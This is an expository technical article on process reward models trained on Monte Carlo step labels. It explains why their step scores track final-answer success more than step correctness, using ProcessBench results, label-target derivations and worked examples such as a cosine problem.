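# Outcome bias in process reward models trained on Monte Carlo step labels

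## Step verifiers and the task of finding the first error

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes its solution as a series of short steps ending with an answer. If a reference answer exists, a program can easily check the model's answer against it. Checking the steps is much harder because a problem can have many correct solutions, so someone or something has to follow the argument rather than compare it with a single text. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. Researchers use PRMs to pick the best of several sampled solutions and to find where a solution went wrong, and some also use the scores as a reward when they train another model.

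Training a process reward model (PRM) requires labels for individual steps, and people who can write them are expensive. Many PRMs therefore learn from Monte Carlo labels, which a computer produces by continuing the solution from each step several times and counting how often the final answer is correct. The scores of PRMs trained on these labels tend to reflect whether the final answer is correct more than whether the step is, which is a fault in a step verifier.

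### Three kinds of checker

The outcome reward model (ORM), or outcome verifier, came first. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a language model to estimate the probability that a candidate solution to a given problem is correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N, where N is the number of samples. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and that the verifier trains on those as positive examples.

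A PRM takes the same problem and solution but returns one score per step. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as a function from a chain of *k* steps to a list of *k* scores between 0 and 1, and counts a step as correct if it is logical and follows from the steps before it.

A PRM differs from an ORM in its labels rather than in the number of scores it produces, since the 2021 verifier already made a prediction after every token. In an early comparison at DeepMind, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of model to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The ORM's label at every step recorded whether the whole solution's final answer matched the reference, while the PRM's label recorded whether the steps so far were correct. Two models can therefore share an architecture, take the same input and output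 scores in the same format while estimating different quantities.

People annotated 1,560 solutions to produce the PRM labels in that experiment. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected human labels on a far larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their labellers marked each step of solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. For most of the project, the team favoured showing them solutions that the current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM trained on it beat an ORM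 at best-of-N. On questions from recent AP and AMC exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time and the ORM's 63.8%.

A prompted critic is a general language model that needs no training for the task. It receives the problem, the solution split into numbered paragraphs, and an instruction to return the number of the first paragraph that contains an error. It writes a review in prose before giving the number, so it can work through the mathematics first, whereas a standard PRM outputs its scores immediately.

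### Turning step scores into one number

Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, but a PRM scores each step. The usual ways to combine the step scores are to take the minimum, the product or the last score, and the choice can change which solution wins. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of one solution 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, and gives each of a rival's three steps 0.80. The rival wins on the minimum, 0.80 to 0.30, and on the product, 0.51 to 0.26. The first solution wins on the last score, 0.90 to 0.80, despite the low score on its second step.

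Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores, which they read as the probability that every step is correct. Using the minimum instead made little difference to their results. When choosing from 1,860 samples per problem, their PRM picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They noted that the product slightly penalises long solutions.

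The results differ for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared the three rules on such a model and found that scoring by the last step worked best, which it noted amounts to using the PRM as an ORM. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) likewise found that last-step scoring did much better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels than for those trained on human labels, where it did not do very well. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, offer an explanation. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest is reasonable. If each score is instead the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on, the scores depend on one another, so multiplying them makes no sense, and the last score already reflects the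 whole solution. The rule that works best can therefore help indicate which of these two probabilities a PRM's scores represent.

### Why the task stops at the first error

Best-of-N only tests whether a checker picks solutions with right answers. A more direct test is to ask it to find the first error in a solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for this, and one of its test cases shows the task and a difficulty in defining it.

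The problem is to find the integer *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small language model wrote the solution, whose steps are numbered from 0. Step 0 correctly states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 568° = cos 208°. Step 2 uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For example, cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2. Step 3 uses the fact that cosine is an even function to get cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which leads to *n* = 28. The solution needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns cos 208° into cos 152° and gives the correct answer, 152.

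A checker should return 2 for this solution. Step 3 is harder to label. Taken alone it is true, since cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but it also carries a false result one step closer to a wrong answer. Two careful readers could label it differently while agreeing on all the mathematics. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3, after which the algebra may be valid but use the wrong number. They therefore ask only for the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none.

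Other researchers have handled the steps after the first error differently. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. They defined a major mistake as a step that contains false information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution, and the second criterion already depends on where the solution can go. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels later steps the same way for one of its analyses and concedes that this may not match how reasoning unfolds. Lightman and colleagues gave their PRM no labels past the first incorrect step. They argued that in a field without easily checked answers, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake.

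The first error can be hard to locate when a solution backtracks. Models that reason at length try approaches and abandon those that fail, so a step that looks wrong may be a detour that later steps repair. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that PRMs given a solution only up to the step in question misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. Giving the model the later steps as well cut this to 15.7%. The problem is probably smaller in ProcessBench, whose solutions are mostly short and come from models that do not reason in this exploratory way.

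To locate the first error from a PRM's step scores, the usual method is to apply a threshold. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, the first step that scores below 0.5 is the predicted error, and if no step does, the solution is predicted to be fully correct. A critic outputs the index of the first incorrect step directly.

### ProcessBench and its score

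ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing test sets. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families generated the solutions. Because the models divided their solutions into steps very unevenly, Zheng and colleagues had another language model redo the paragraph breaks and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still found the Olympiad problems hard. They hesitated so much when unsure of the right approach that the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same verdict, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge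 that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard cases, so the benchmark could be somewhat easier than its source material.

| Problem set | Level | Solutions with an error | Fully correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 207 | 193 |
| MATH | Competition | 594 | 406 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 |

The team had sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but the columns are uneven because the experts also found errors in solutions whose answers were right.

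With two unequal groups, plain accuracy would mislead. The benchmark's score, which Zheng and colleagues call F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × *a*(error) × *a*(correct) / (*a*(error) + *a*(correct))

Here *a*(error) is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names the exact step where the first error occurs, not an earlier or later one, and *a*(correct) is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an open PRM with seven billion parameters, located 32.4% of the first errors on GSM8K and passed 91.7% of the correct solutions. Its F1 is 2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average is, which here would be 62, so a model cannot score well by approving nearly everything. A model that never reported an error would pass 100% of the correct solutions but have an F1 of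 zero.

The overall ProcessBench score is the average of the four F1 values. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which learned from Monte Carlo labels, scored 31.5 in the original evaluation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers), scored 87.9 with only a prompt. On Omni-MATH, the PRM found the first error in 14.2% of the flawed solutions, and o1-mini found it in 74.8%. This is odd because the PRM was built to judge steps, while o1-mini had no special training for the task. Newer PRMs score much closer to o1-mini. The best one from Zhang and colleagues, in the *Lessons* paper, reached 78.3. Prompted models still score higher than that. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.4 for Google's Gemini-3.8-flash with its thinking mode on.

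One possible cause of the 56-point gap between o1-mini and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a step by whether the final answer is, or is likely to be, correct instead of by the step itself. A checker with this bias will pass a false step if the right answer still looks reachable, and will give a low score to a true step if the problem is so hard that the final answer will probably be wrong. ProcessBench penalizes both mistakes. But the two models also differ in ways unrelated to labels, above all in that o1-mini reasons at length before giving a verdict, so the gap can't be attributed to Monte Carlo labelling alone.

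## What a Monte Carlo step label measures

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B on automatically generated labels to avoid paying annotators, so they needed a definition of a good step that a program could check. They defined a step's quality as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times. This suits Go, where a good position is one that tends to win. But a step in a mathematical solution is also true or false regardless of who continues the solution or how well they do it, and the definition doesn't take this into account.

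### From a solution to its labels

The procedure starts from a problem with a known answer and a solution that a language model has written. It also needs a completer, which is a language model that finishes partial solutions. The labelling then runs as follows:

1. Split the solution into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. Take the prefix that ends with the first step. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps so far.
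3. Have the completer continue from the prefix to a final answer *k* times, with random sampling so that the continuations differ. Each continuation is a rollout.
4. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the reference answer and count the matches.
5. Turn the count into a label. A soft label is the share of rollouts that match. A hard label is 1 if at least one rollout matches and 0 if none does.
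6. Move on to the prefix that ends with the next step, and repeat until the solution ends.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) scores each rollout 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the mean of these scores, and the hard label is their maximum. No one checks the step itself, so it affects its own label only by making the completer more or less likely to reach the right answer.

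Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and removed duplicates. They then ran eight rollouts per step, using LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, as the completer. This gave them labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, which by their count is four times the size of PRM800K.

The PRM then reads each solution and outputs a score *p* between 0 and 1 at the end of every step. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the score and the label *y*:

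loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Wang and colleagues used hard labels because having only two possible labels let them train the model to output one of two special tokens, meaning "has potential" and "no potential", without changing the usual language-model training code. These names describe the labels more accurately than "correct" and "incorrect" would. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems with images, kept hard labels for the same reason. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on soft labels instead, with the estimated share as the target probability. In the *Lessons* paper, Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds, using cross-entropy for the hard labels and squared error, (*p* − *y*)², for the soft ones. They also deleted every step after the first one labeled 0, on the grounds that the validity of later steps no longer matters.

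### Finding the failing prefix with fewer rollouts

Rollouts take a lot of compute. At eight rollouts per step, a 16-step solution needs 128. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses a binary search to reduce the number of rollouts.

The search takes a solution that probably contains an error and runs *k* rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half, and it keeps halving in this way until one step remains. For a solution with *M* steps, the number of rollouts grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*, so the 16-step solution needs about 32 rollouts instead of 128. In one illustration by Luo and colleagues, a quarter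 of the rollouts succeed from the end of step 4, then half from step 6 and none from step 7, so the algorithm records step 7 as the first error.

OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It prioritizes rollouts that reach a wrong answer from a prefix with a high success rate, because the completer should have been able to avoid those mistakes. With the same amount of compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million training examples, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step separately.

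Luo and colleagues state that the binary search assumes no false positives or negatives, so a prefix must be free of errors if some rollout from it succeeds and must contain an error if every rollout fails. Suppose a solution has a false step before its midpoint, and the completer recovers from it in one of eight rollouts. The algorithm then rules out the first half, which contains the error. If the solution ends in a wrong answer, the rollouts must stop succeeding somewhere in the second half, and the algorithm records the step where this happens as the first error. The binary search takes less computation than putting a hard label on every step, but both methods would place this error too late because both count a step as good if any rollout from it succeeds.

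### What the trained model estimates

The value *v* of a prefix is the probability that a given completer reaches the correct answer from it. Each rollout succeeds with probability *v*, so the number of successes in *k* independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this setup in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. They treat the reward as the success probability of the whole prefix rather than a judgment of the latest step alone.

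The soft label, the share of rollouts that succeed, is an unbiased estimate of the value *v*, as *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) notes. Its variance with *k* rollouts is *v*(1 − *v*)/*k*, so the estimate is rough when *k* is small. With eight rollouts and a value of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.18.

The PRM receives only the text of the prefix, not the rollouts, so the best prediction it can make is the average label that such a prefix would receive. If *m* is this average and *p* is the PRM's score, the average cross-entropy is −[*m* log *p* + (1 − *m*) log(1 − *p*)]. Its derivative with respect to *p* is −*m*/*p* + (1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = *m*. The derivative for squared error, 2(*p* − *m*), is zero at the same point, so an ideal model would make the same prediction under either loss.

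It remains to find *m*. For soft labels it is *v*. For hard labels it is the probability that at least one rollout succeeds. All *k* rollouts fail with probability (1 − *v*)^*k*, so

*m* = 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k*

The table gives this target for a few values.

| Value of the prefix | Soft-label target | Hard-label target, 4 rollouts | Hard-label target, 8 rollouts | Hard-label target, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
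| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.996 | above 0.999 |

With eight rollouts, a prefix from which the completer fails nine times out of ten still gets a positive label 57% of the time. If it fails 19 times out of 20, the prefix gets a positive label 34% of the time. Extra rollouts bring a soft label closer to *v*, but they push a hard label towards 1 for every prefix that the completer can ever complete correctly. Wang and colleagues saw this when they compared both kinds of label with their own judgement of 160 steps. The hard labels became less accurate beyond four rollouts, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) reports that the number of rollouts has a similar effect on results for whole problems.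 Among problems with no success in eight attempts, 19.31% had one by the sixteenth, and very few of the rest succeeded later.

Neither target contains a term for whether the step is true. Truth affects them only through *v*, which tends to be lower after a false step because the right answer is harder to reach. This is why PRMs can learn something about errors from these labels. But *v* also depends on how hard the problem is and how good the completer is. *Athena* names both as influences on hard labels, along with the number of samples. A completer can recover from a false step if it is strong, or fail after a true one if it is weak. *SCAN* (2025) concludes that a PRM trained on such labels only estimates the completer's potential to reach the right answer from the current step.

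The mismatch is only partly noise in the labels, though people often describe it that way. Sampling noise shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, but even with infinitely many rollouts, a soft label would equal *v*, which is not the correctness of the step. The results of Li and colleagues fit this distinction. Their PRM predicts both the value and how reliable that prediction is, and it trains on the raw count of successes so that a rough estimate of the success rate isn't treated as exact. Across four base models, it picked right answers from 16 candidates more often than a standard PRM did, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average. For detecting step errors, they claim only that the method preserves the standard PRM's ability.

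An example that Wang and colleagues use to showcase their PRM also makes more sense if we read the score as a value. The problem, from a Hungarian national exam, concerns an arithmetic sequence that starts with 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that the PRM ranked highest gives the right 13th term, −18, but its second step gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d*, where *d* is the common difference. The correct sum is 108 + 15*d*. The PRM gave this step 0.85. A rival solution, which ends in a wrong answer, has 90 + 15*d* at the same point, and the PRM gave that step 0.53. Both sums are wrong, but the one in the solution that reached the right answer scored much higher. A single pair of solutions proves little, and the PRM may simply have missed the first error.

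### The cosine solution with rollout labels

The earlier problem of finding *n* with cos *n*° = cos 568° shows how the two kinds of label behave around a first error. The solution went wrong at step 2 and ended with 28 instead of 152. Suppose that a completer continues eight times from each prefix. **The counts in this table are invented for illustration.**

| Step | Content | Correct? | Rollouts that reach 152 (invented) | Soft label | Hard label |
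|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No, this is the first error | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | cos(−28°) = cos 28°, so *n* = 28 | The identity is true, but the answer is wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two rollouts could recover from step 2 by finding that cos 208° is negative while cos(−28°) is positive, then returning to 208° and using the right identity. After step 3 the solution already has a number in the required range, so there is little to prompt the completer to recheck earlier steps, and every rollout keeps the wrong answer.

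The hard labels are 1, 1 and 0, which puts the first error at step 3, but it is actually at step 2. A PRM that learned to reproduce these labels would accept the false identity in step 2 and flag the error one step late. ProcessBench would count its answer as a miss, even though the PRM had flagged an error in the solution.

The soft labels do better here. They fall from 0.875 to 0.25 at step 2, so a cut-off of 0.5 would find the error. But a correct opening to an Olympiad problem would also be labelled 0.25 if the completer solved the problem from there in a quarter of its attempts. The drop between two steps is more informative than the level, since the Olympiad opening may involve no drop. Standard training, however, uses the level as the target.

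### How this resembles an outcome verifier

The outcome verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 had nearly the same target. It made a prediction after each token, and the training label for every prediction was the final result of the whole solution. They noted that these predictions can be viewed as a value function over tokens. Compared with a verifier that made a single prediction at the end of the solution, this one learned more slowly at first but ended up better and overfitted less. They guessed that the harder task helped the model learn to evaluate the reasoning along the way instead of memorising final answers.

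The hand-picked examples support this to some extent. On one correct solution, the verifier's score starts uncertain and rises as the solution proceeds. On another solution, it drops after a clear mistake. A third solution reaches the right answer through a faulty explanation and gets a low score. Labels based on final answers can therefore teach a model to penalize bad steps, since bad steps often precede wrong answers.

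Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved that such a model estimates the probability of a right answer given a prefix. They sample many solutions to a problem, label every step of each solution with its final result, and train with squared error. The score that minimises the loss for a prefix is the share of sampled solutions passing through it that end in the right answer, which estimates this probability. The probability is a value in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the total reward expected from a state onward, because the only reward here is a 1 for a correct final answer.

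The proof is the earlier argument with *k* = 1, where the single rollout is the rest of the solution. With one rollout, hard and soft labels are the same, because 1 − (1 − *v*)¹ = *v*. The next table compares these models with a PRM trained on human labels.

| Model | Label at a step | Continuations behind the label | What an ideal model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier with a score at every token or step | Whether this solution's final answer is right | One, by the model that wrote the solution | Value for the model that wrote the solution |
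| PRM with soft Monte Carlo labels | Share of rollouts that succeed | *k*, by the completer | Value for the completer |
| PRM with hard Monte Carlo labels | Whether any rollout succeeds | *k*, by the completer | 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k* for the completer |
| PRM with human labels | Whether the annotator judged the step correct | None | Probability that an annotator would judge the step correct |

If the same model writes and completes the solutions, with the same sampling settings, an outcome verifier and a PRM with soft labels have the same target. In *Math-Shepherd*, the completer was a different model from the ones that wrote the solutions, so the two targets would differ somewhat. Zhang and colleagues used a completer the same size as the model that wrote the solution, which brings the targets closer.

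The labels also differ in how much they vary around the target. An outcome verifier gets one result per solution, so if a solution has nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten are labelled 0. The model then has to average over other solutions to learn that the first nine were promising. Rollouts do part of this averaging before training, and using eight instead of one cuts the variance of a soft label to an eighth. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes copying the final result to every step as more data-efficient but less accurate.

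They also compared copied final results with Monte Carlo labels in a model that has one output for step correctness and another for value. Using a Qwen2.5-7B base, the model chose among 512 solutions per problem on a 500-problem subset of MATH. It chose correctly 61.1% of the time when the value output was trained on copied final results, 62.8% with hard Monte Carlo labels, and 63.4% with soft ones. The rollouts therefore improved answer selection by about two percentage points.

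Even this difference disappears at the last step. Once a solution has stated its answer, a completer has nothing left to do, so the value is either 0 or 1 and the Monte Carlo label is the same as an ORM's label. This helps explain why the last score worked so well in best-of-N for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

The differences are in how one estimates the value and, for hard labels, also in the scale on which the model reports it. The difference from a PRM trained on human labels is larger, because a human label doesn't depend on any continuation. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe a PRM as evaluating whether the current step is correct, which is already settled, and a value model as predicting future success, so training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels adds prediction to a model meant for evaluation. Chen and colleagues likewise class such PRMs as a type of value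 model. Yu and colleagues regard the forward-looking target as an advantage when the model has to guide a search for answers, and it may well be the right target for that use.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

Hard and soft labels have different targets, but Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on them performed similarly on ProcessBench. Their training set had about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions per problem and eight rollouts per step. Both PRMs had an average F1 of 40.2, and they differed by at most about three points on each of the eight accuracies used to compute it.

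One reason is that, for a fixed number of rollouts, the hard-label target 1 − (1 − *v*)^*k* rises with *v*. Ideal hard-label and soft-label models would therefore rank all prefixes in the same order and, with a suitable threshold for each, flag the same steps. Their scores would differ only in scale. With eight rollouts, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a value of about 0.08 for the hard-label model and 0.5 for the soft-label model. Zhang and colleagues give another reason, that noise in the labels hid any difference. After they filtered the data with a second judge, hard labels did clearly better.

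One objection to soft labels is that many correct steps get labels below 1, which makes it harder for the model to separate good steps from bad ones. *From Static to Dynamic* defends soft labels by arguing that estimates near 0.5 are uncertain and contribute weaker gradients, so they do little harm. But the gradients are weak only when the model's score is also near 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the model's raw output, before its conversion to a probability, is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the model's score and *y* is the label. If the model rightly gives a correct step 0.95 and the label is 0.5, the gradient is 0.45. This pulls the score down strongly, which is wrong for a step verifier but would be right for a value model.

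Other experiments disagree on whether soft or hard labels work better. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on the two. Luo and colleagues, on a small test set of steps from MATH problems, measured 70.1% accuracy with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. The tests and training data differ too much to say which result should apply to a new case.

The results on the threshold are more consistent, though they come from a single study. Hard labels are very lenient because they count a step as correct if any rollout succeeds. Using three million training examples, Zhang and colleagues raised the required share of successful rollouts from 1/8 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8. Performance got worse as the threshold rose, both in best-of-8 and on ProcessBench, although the cosine example suggests that a stricter rule would catch more errors. They recommend keeping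 the lenient rule.

A stricter rule reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Under the binomial distribution, a prefix with a value of 0.25 and eight rollouts gets a positive label 90% of the time if one success is enough, but only 11% of the time if half the rollouts must succeed. The false identity in the cosine solution and the flawless opening of the Olympiad problem both have this value, so no threshold can separate them. The stricter rule lowers the error rate for the false identity from 90% to 11%, but raises it for the flawless opening from 10% to 89%.

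Which effect is larger depends on how many true and false steps have values in this range, and true steps are far more common overall. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3.17 million labelled steps from problems with images, with 16 rollouts per step. Only 3.57% of the steps had no successful rollout, and on average 86% of the rollouts succeeded. The 3.57% must leave out some false steps, because a false step with even one lucky rollout isn't counted. Still, with so few errors in the data, a stricter rule probably mislabels more true steps than it catches false ones. The mislabelled steps would also come mostly from hard problems, where true steps often have low values, so the PRM would learn to flag errors in correct solutions to those problems.

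The lenient rule can also mislabel steps. In the same work, the group trained PRMs on two subsets, each a quarter of the full data. One contained the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and the other favoured solutions with both positive and negative labels. Negative labels made up a similar share of both, 12.6% and 11.0%, but the average success rate was 60% in the low-success subset and 72% in the mixed one. The mixed subset produced the better PRM. The group explains this by arguing that when only a few of 16 rollouts succeed, they often succeed by accident, for instance because the completer corrects an earlier mistake, so the step is labelled positive when it should be negative. Steps with one or two successes are therefore poor training examples under either rule, because a positive label accepts false steps that the completer happened to repair, and a negative label rejects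 true steps in problems that the completer can rarely solve.

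## Where Monte Carlo labels and step correctness disagree

A hard Monte Carlo label marks a wrong step as correct (a false positive) if at least one rollout after it reaches the reference answer, and marks a correct step as wrong (a false negative) if every rollout after it fails. Soft labels can similarly be too high for a wrong step and too low for a correct one.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues show how false positives affect a PRM. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly divides out 3 and 7, leaving 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. In fact 481 is 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels gave the false step a score of 0.889. This is too high for an incorrect step, but it is plausible as a prediction of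 the step's Monte Carlo label. A completer can notice the mistake by trying to divide 481 by 13, and the step gets a positive label if just one of eight rollouts does this and reaches the right answer.

A completer can also reach the right answer without correcting a mistake, either because the answer doesn't depend on it or because a second mistake cancels it. In the Hungarian exam problem, the solution that Wang and colleagues' PRM ranked highest gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d* instead of 108 + 15*d*, but still ends with the right 13th term, −18.

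*SCAN*, by Ding, Shi and colleagues, includes an Olympiad problem that can illustrate a false negative. The problem asks for all positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = (*abc*)². Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model, solved it in one of eight attempts. The successful attempt begins by correctly showing that the three numbers can't all be equal, since this would require *a*³ = 3, which no integer satisfies. If the same model is the completer and has a one-in-eight chance of success after this step, there is a (7/8)⁸, or about 34%, probability that all eight rollouts fail and the correct step is labeled 0.

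The chance of mislabeling at least one correct step grows with the number of steps. If five correct steps in a row each have a 0.656 chance of a positive label, the chance that all five get one is 0.656⁵, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, the labels place the first error at one of these correct steps.

### Sampling error and the gap that remains

Two different things can make a soft label wrong about a step. Let *c* be 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not, let *v* be the value of the prefix that ends with the step, and let *y* be the soft label from *k* rollouts. The label's error is then

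*y* − *c* = (*y* − *v*) + (*v* − *c*)

The first part is sampling error, the difference between the observed share of successes and the completer's true success rate. The second is the gap between value and step correctness. Since *y* equals *v* on average, the cross term vanishes when we square and average:

average of (*y* − *c*)² = *v*(1 − *v*)/*k* + (*v* − *c*)²

The number of rollouts appears only in the first term. The table works this out for four steps, with values chosen for illustration.

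| Step | Value | Sampling term, 8 rollouts | Sampling term, 64 rollouts | Gap term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True step, easy problem | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| True step, hard problem | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.563 |
| False step, completer seldom recovers | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| False step, completer usually recovers | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.810 |

With eight rollouts, sampling causes about half of the error for the correct step in an easy problem, so running more rollouts is worthwhile. For the correct step in a hard problem, sampling causes about 4% of the error, and the other 96% would remain even with unlimited rollouts.

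With hard labels, extra rollouts make false negatives less likely but false positives more likely. At a value of 0.25, going from 8 rollouts to 16 cuts the chance of a false negative on a correct step from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of a false positive on a wrong step from 90% to 99%.

### Are the labels biased or just noisy?

Researchers appear to disagree about whether bias or variance causes most of the error in Monte Carlo labels. Sun, Li and colleagues argue in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (AAAI 2026) that the error comes mainly from high variance rather than bias. They prove that the soft label is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator of the value, which means that no other estimator that uses the same *k* rollouts and is right on average varies less. Getting a better estimate therefore requires either more rollouts or other information.

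Their method, ComMCS, takes that information from the next step. A prefix's value is the average value of the longer prefixes the completer could produce by adding one step. So if the completer wrote the next step, the success rate measured there is also an unbiased estimate for the current step, and a weighted average of the two estimates can vary less than either. In a simulation, eight rollouts combined this way were about as precise as ten ordinary ones. The effect on answer selection was mixed. When choosing among 32 solutions on the 500-problem MATH subset, a verifier built on a DeepSeek model picked a right answer 25.8% of the time with ComMCS and 23.6% without it, while one built on a Qwen model scored 29.0% both ways.

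Ding and colleagues describe a "model-dependent bias" in Monte Carlo labels, because the same step gets a higher score when a stronger model completes the solution. Xie and colleagues object that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it.

Both sides are right, because they measure bias against different things. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of the value, but as an estimate of step correctness it has a bias of *v* − *c*. Sun, Li and colleagues distinguish verifiers that predict success from verifiers that judge the current step, and they study the first kind. They tested their verifiers only on answer selection, through best-of-N and beam search, which extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. Their results are evidence that less noisy labels make a somewhat better value model, but they leave open whether such a model would find more wrong steps.

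Variance is a less convincing explanation for bad labels on hard problems. *MM-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematics problems with images, attributes unstable labels to high variance among rollouts, especially on long or complex reasoning chains. Zhang and colleagues likewise call estimates from eight rollouts crude and highly variable. But the variance *v*(1 − *v*)/*k* is largest when the completer succeeds half the time, and it shrinks as success becomes rare. If a completer succeeds from a correct step once in a hundred attempts, the soft label over eight rollouts is almost always 0, with a standard deviation of only about 0.035.

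### Where the labels put the first error

Ding and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake against the expert labels in ProcessBench. Their completers were four open models, two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer ran eight rollouts from a step, and the team took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted first error. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch. Its success rate, which they call "self-confidence", estimates the value before the first step.

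The labels placed the first error too early mostly on problems the completer rarely solved. This fits the Olympiad example above, where correct steps get no successful rollouts because the problem is too hard.

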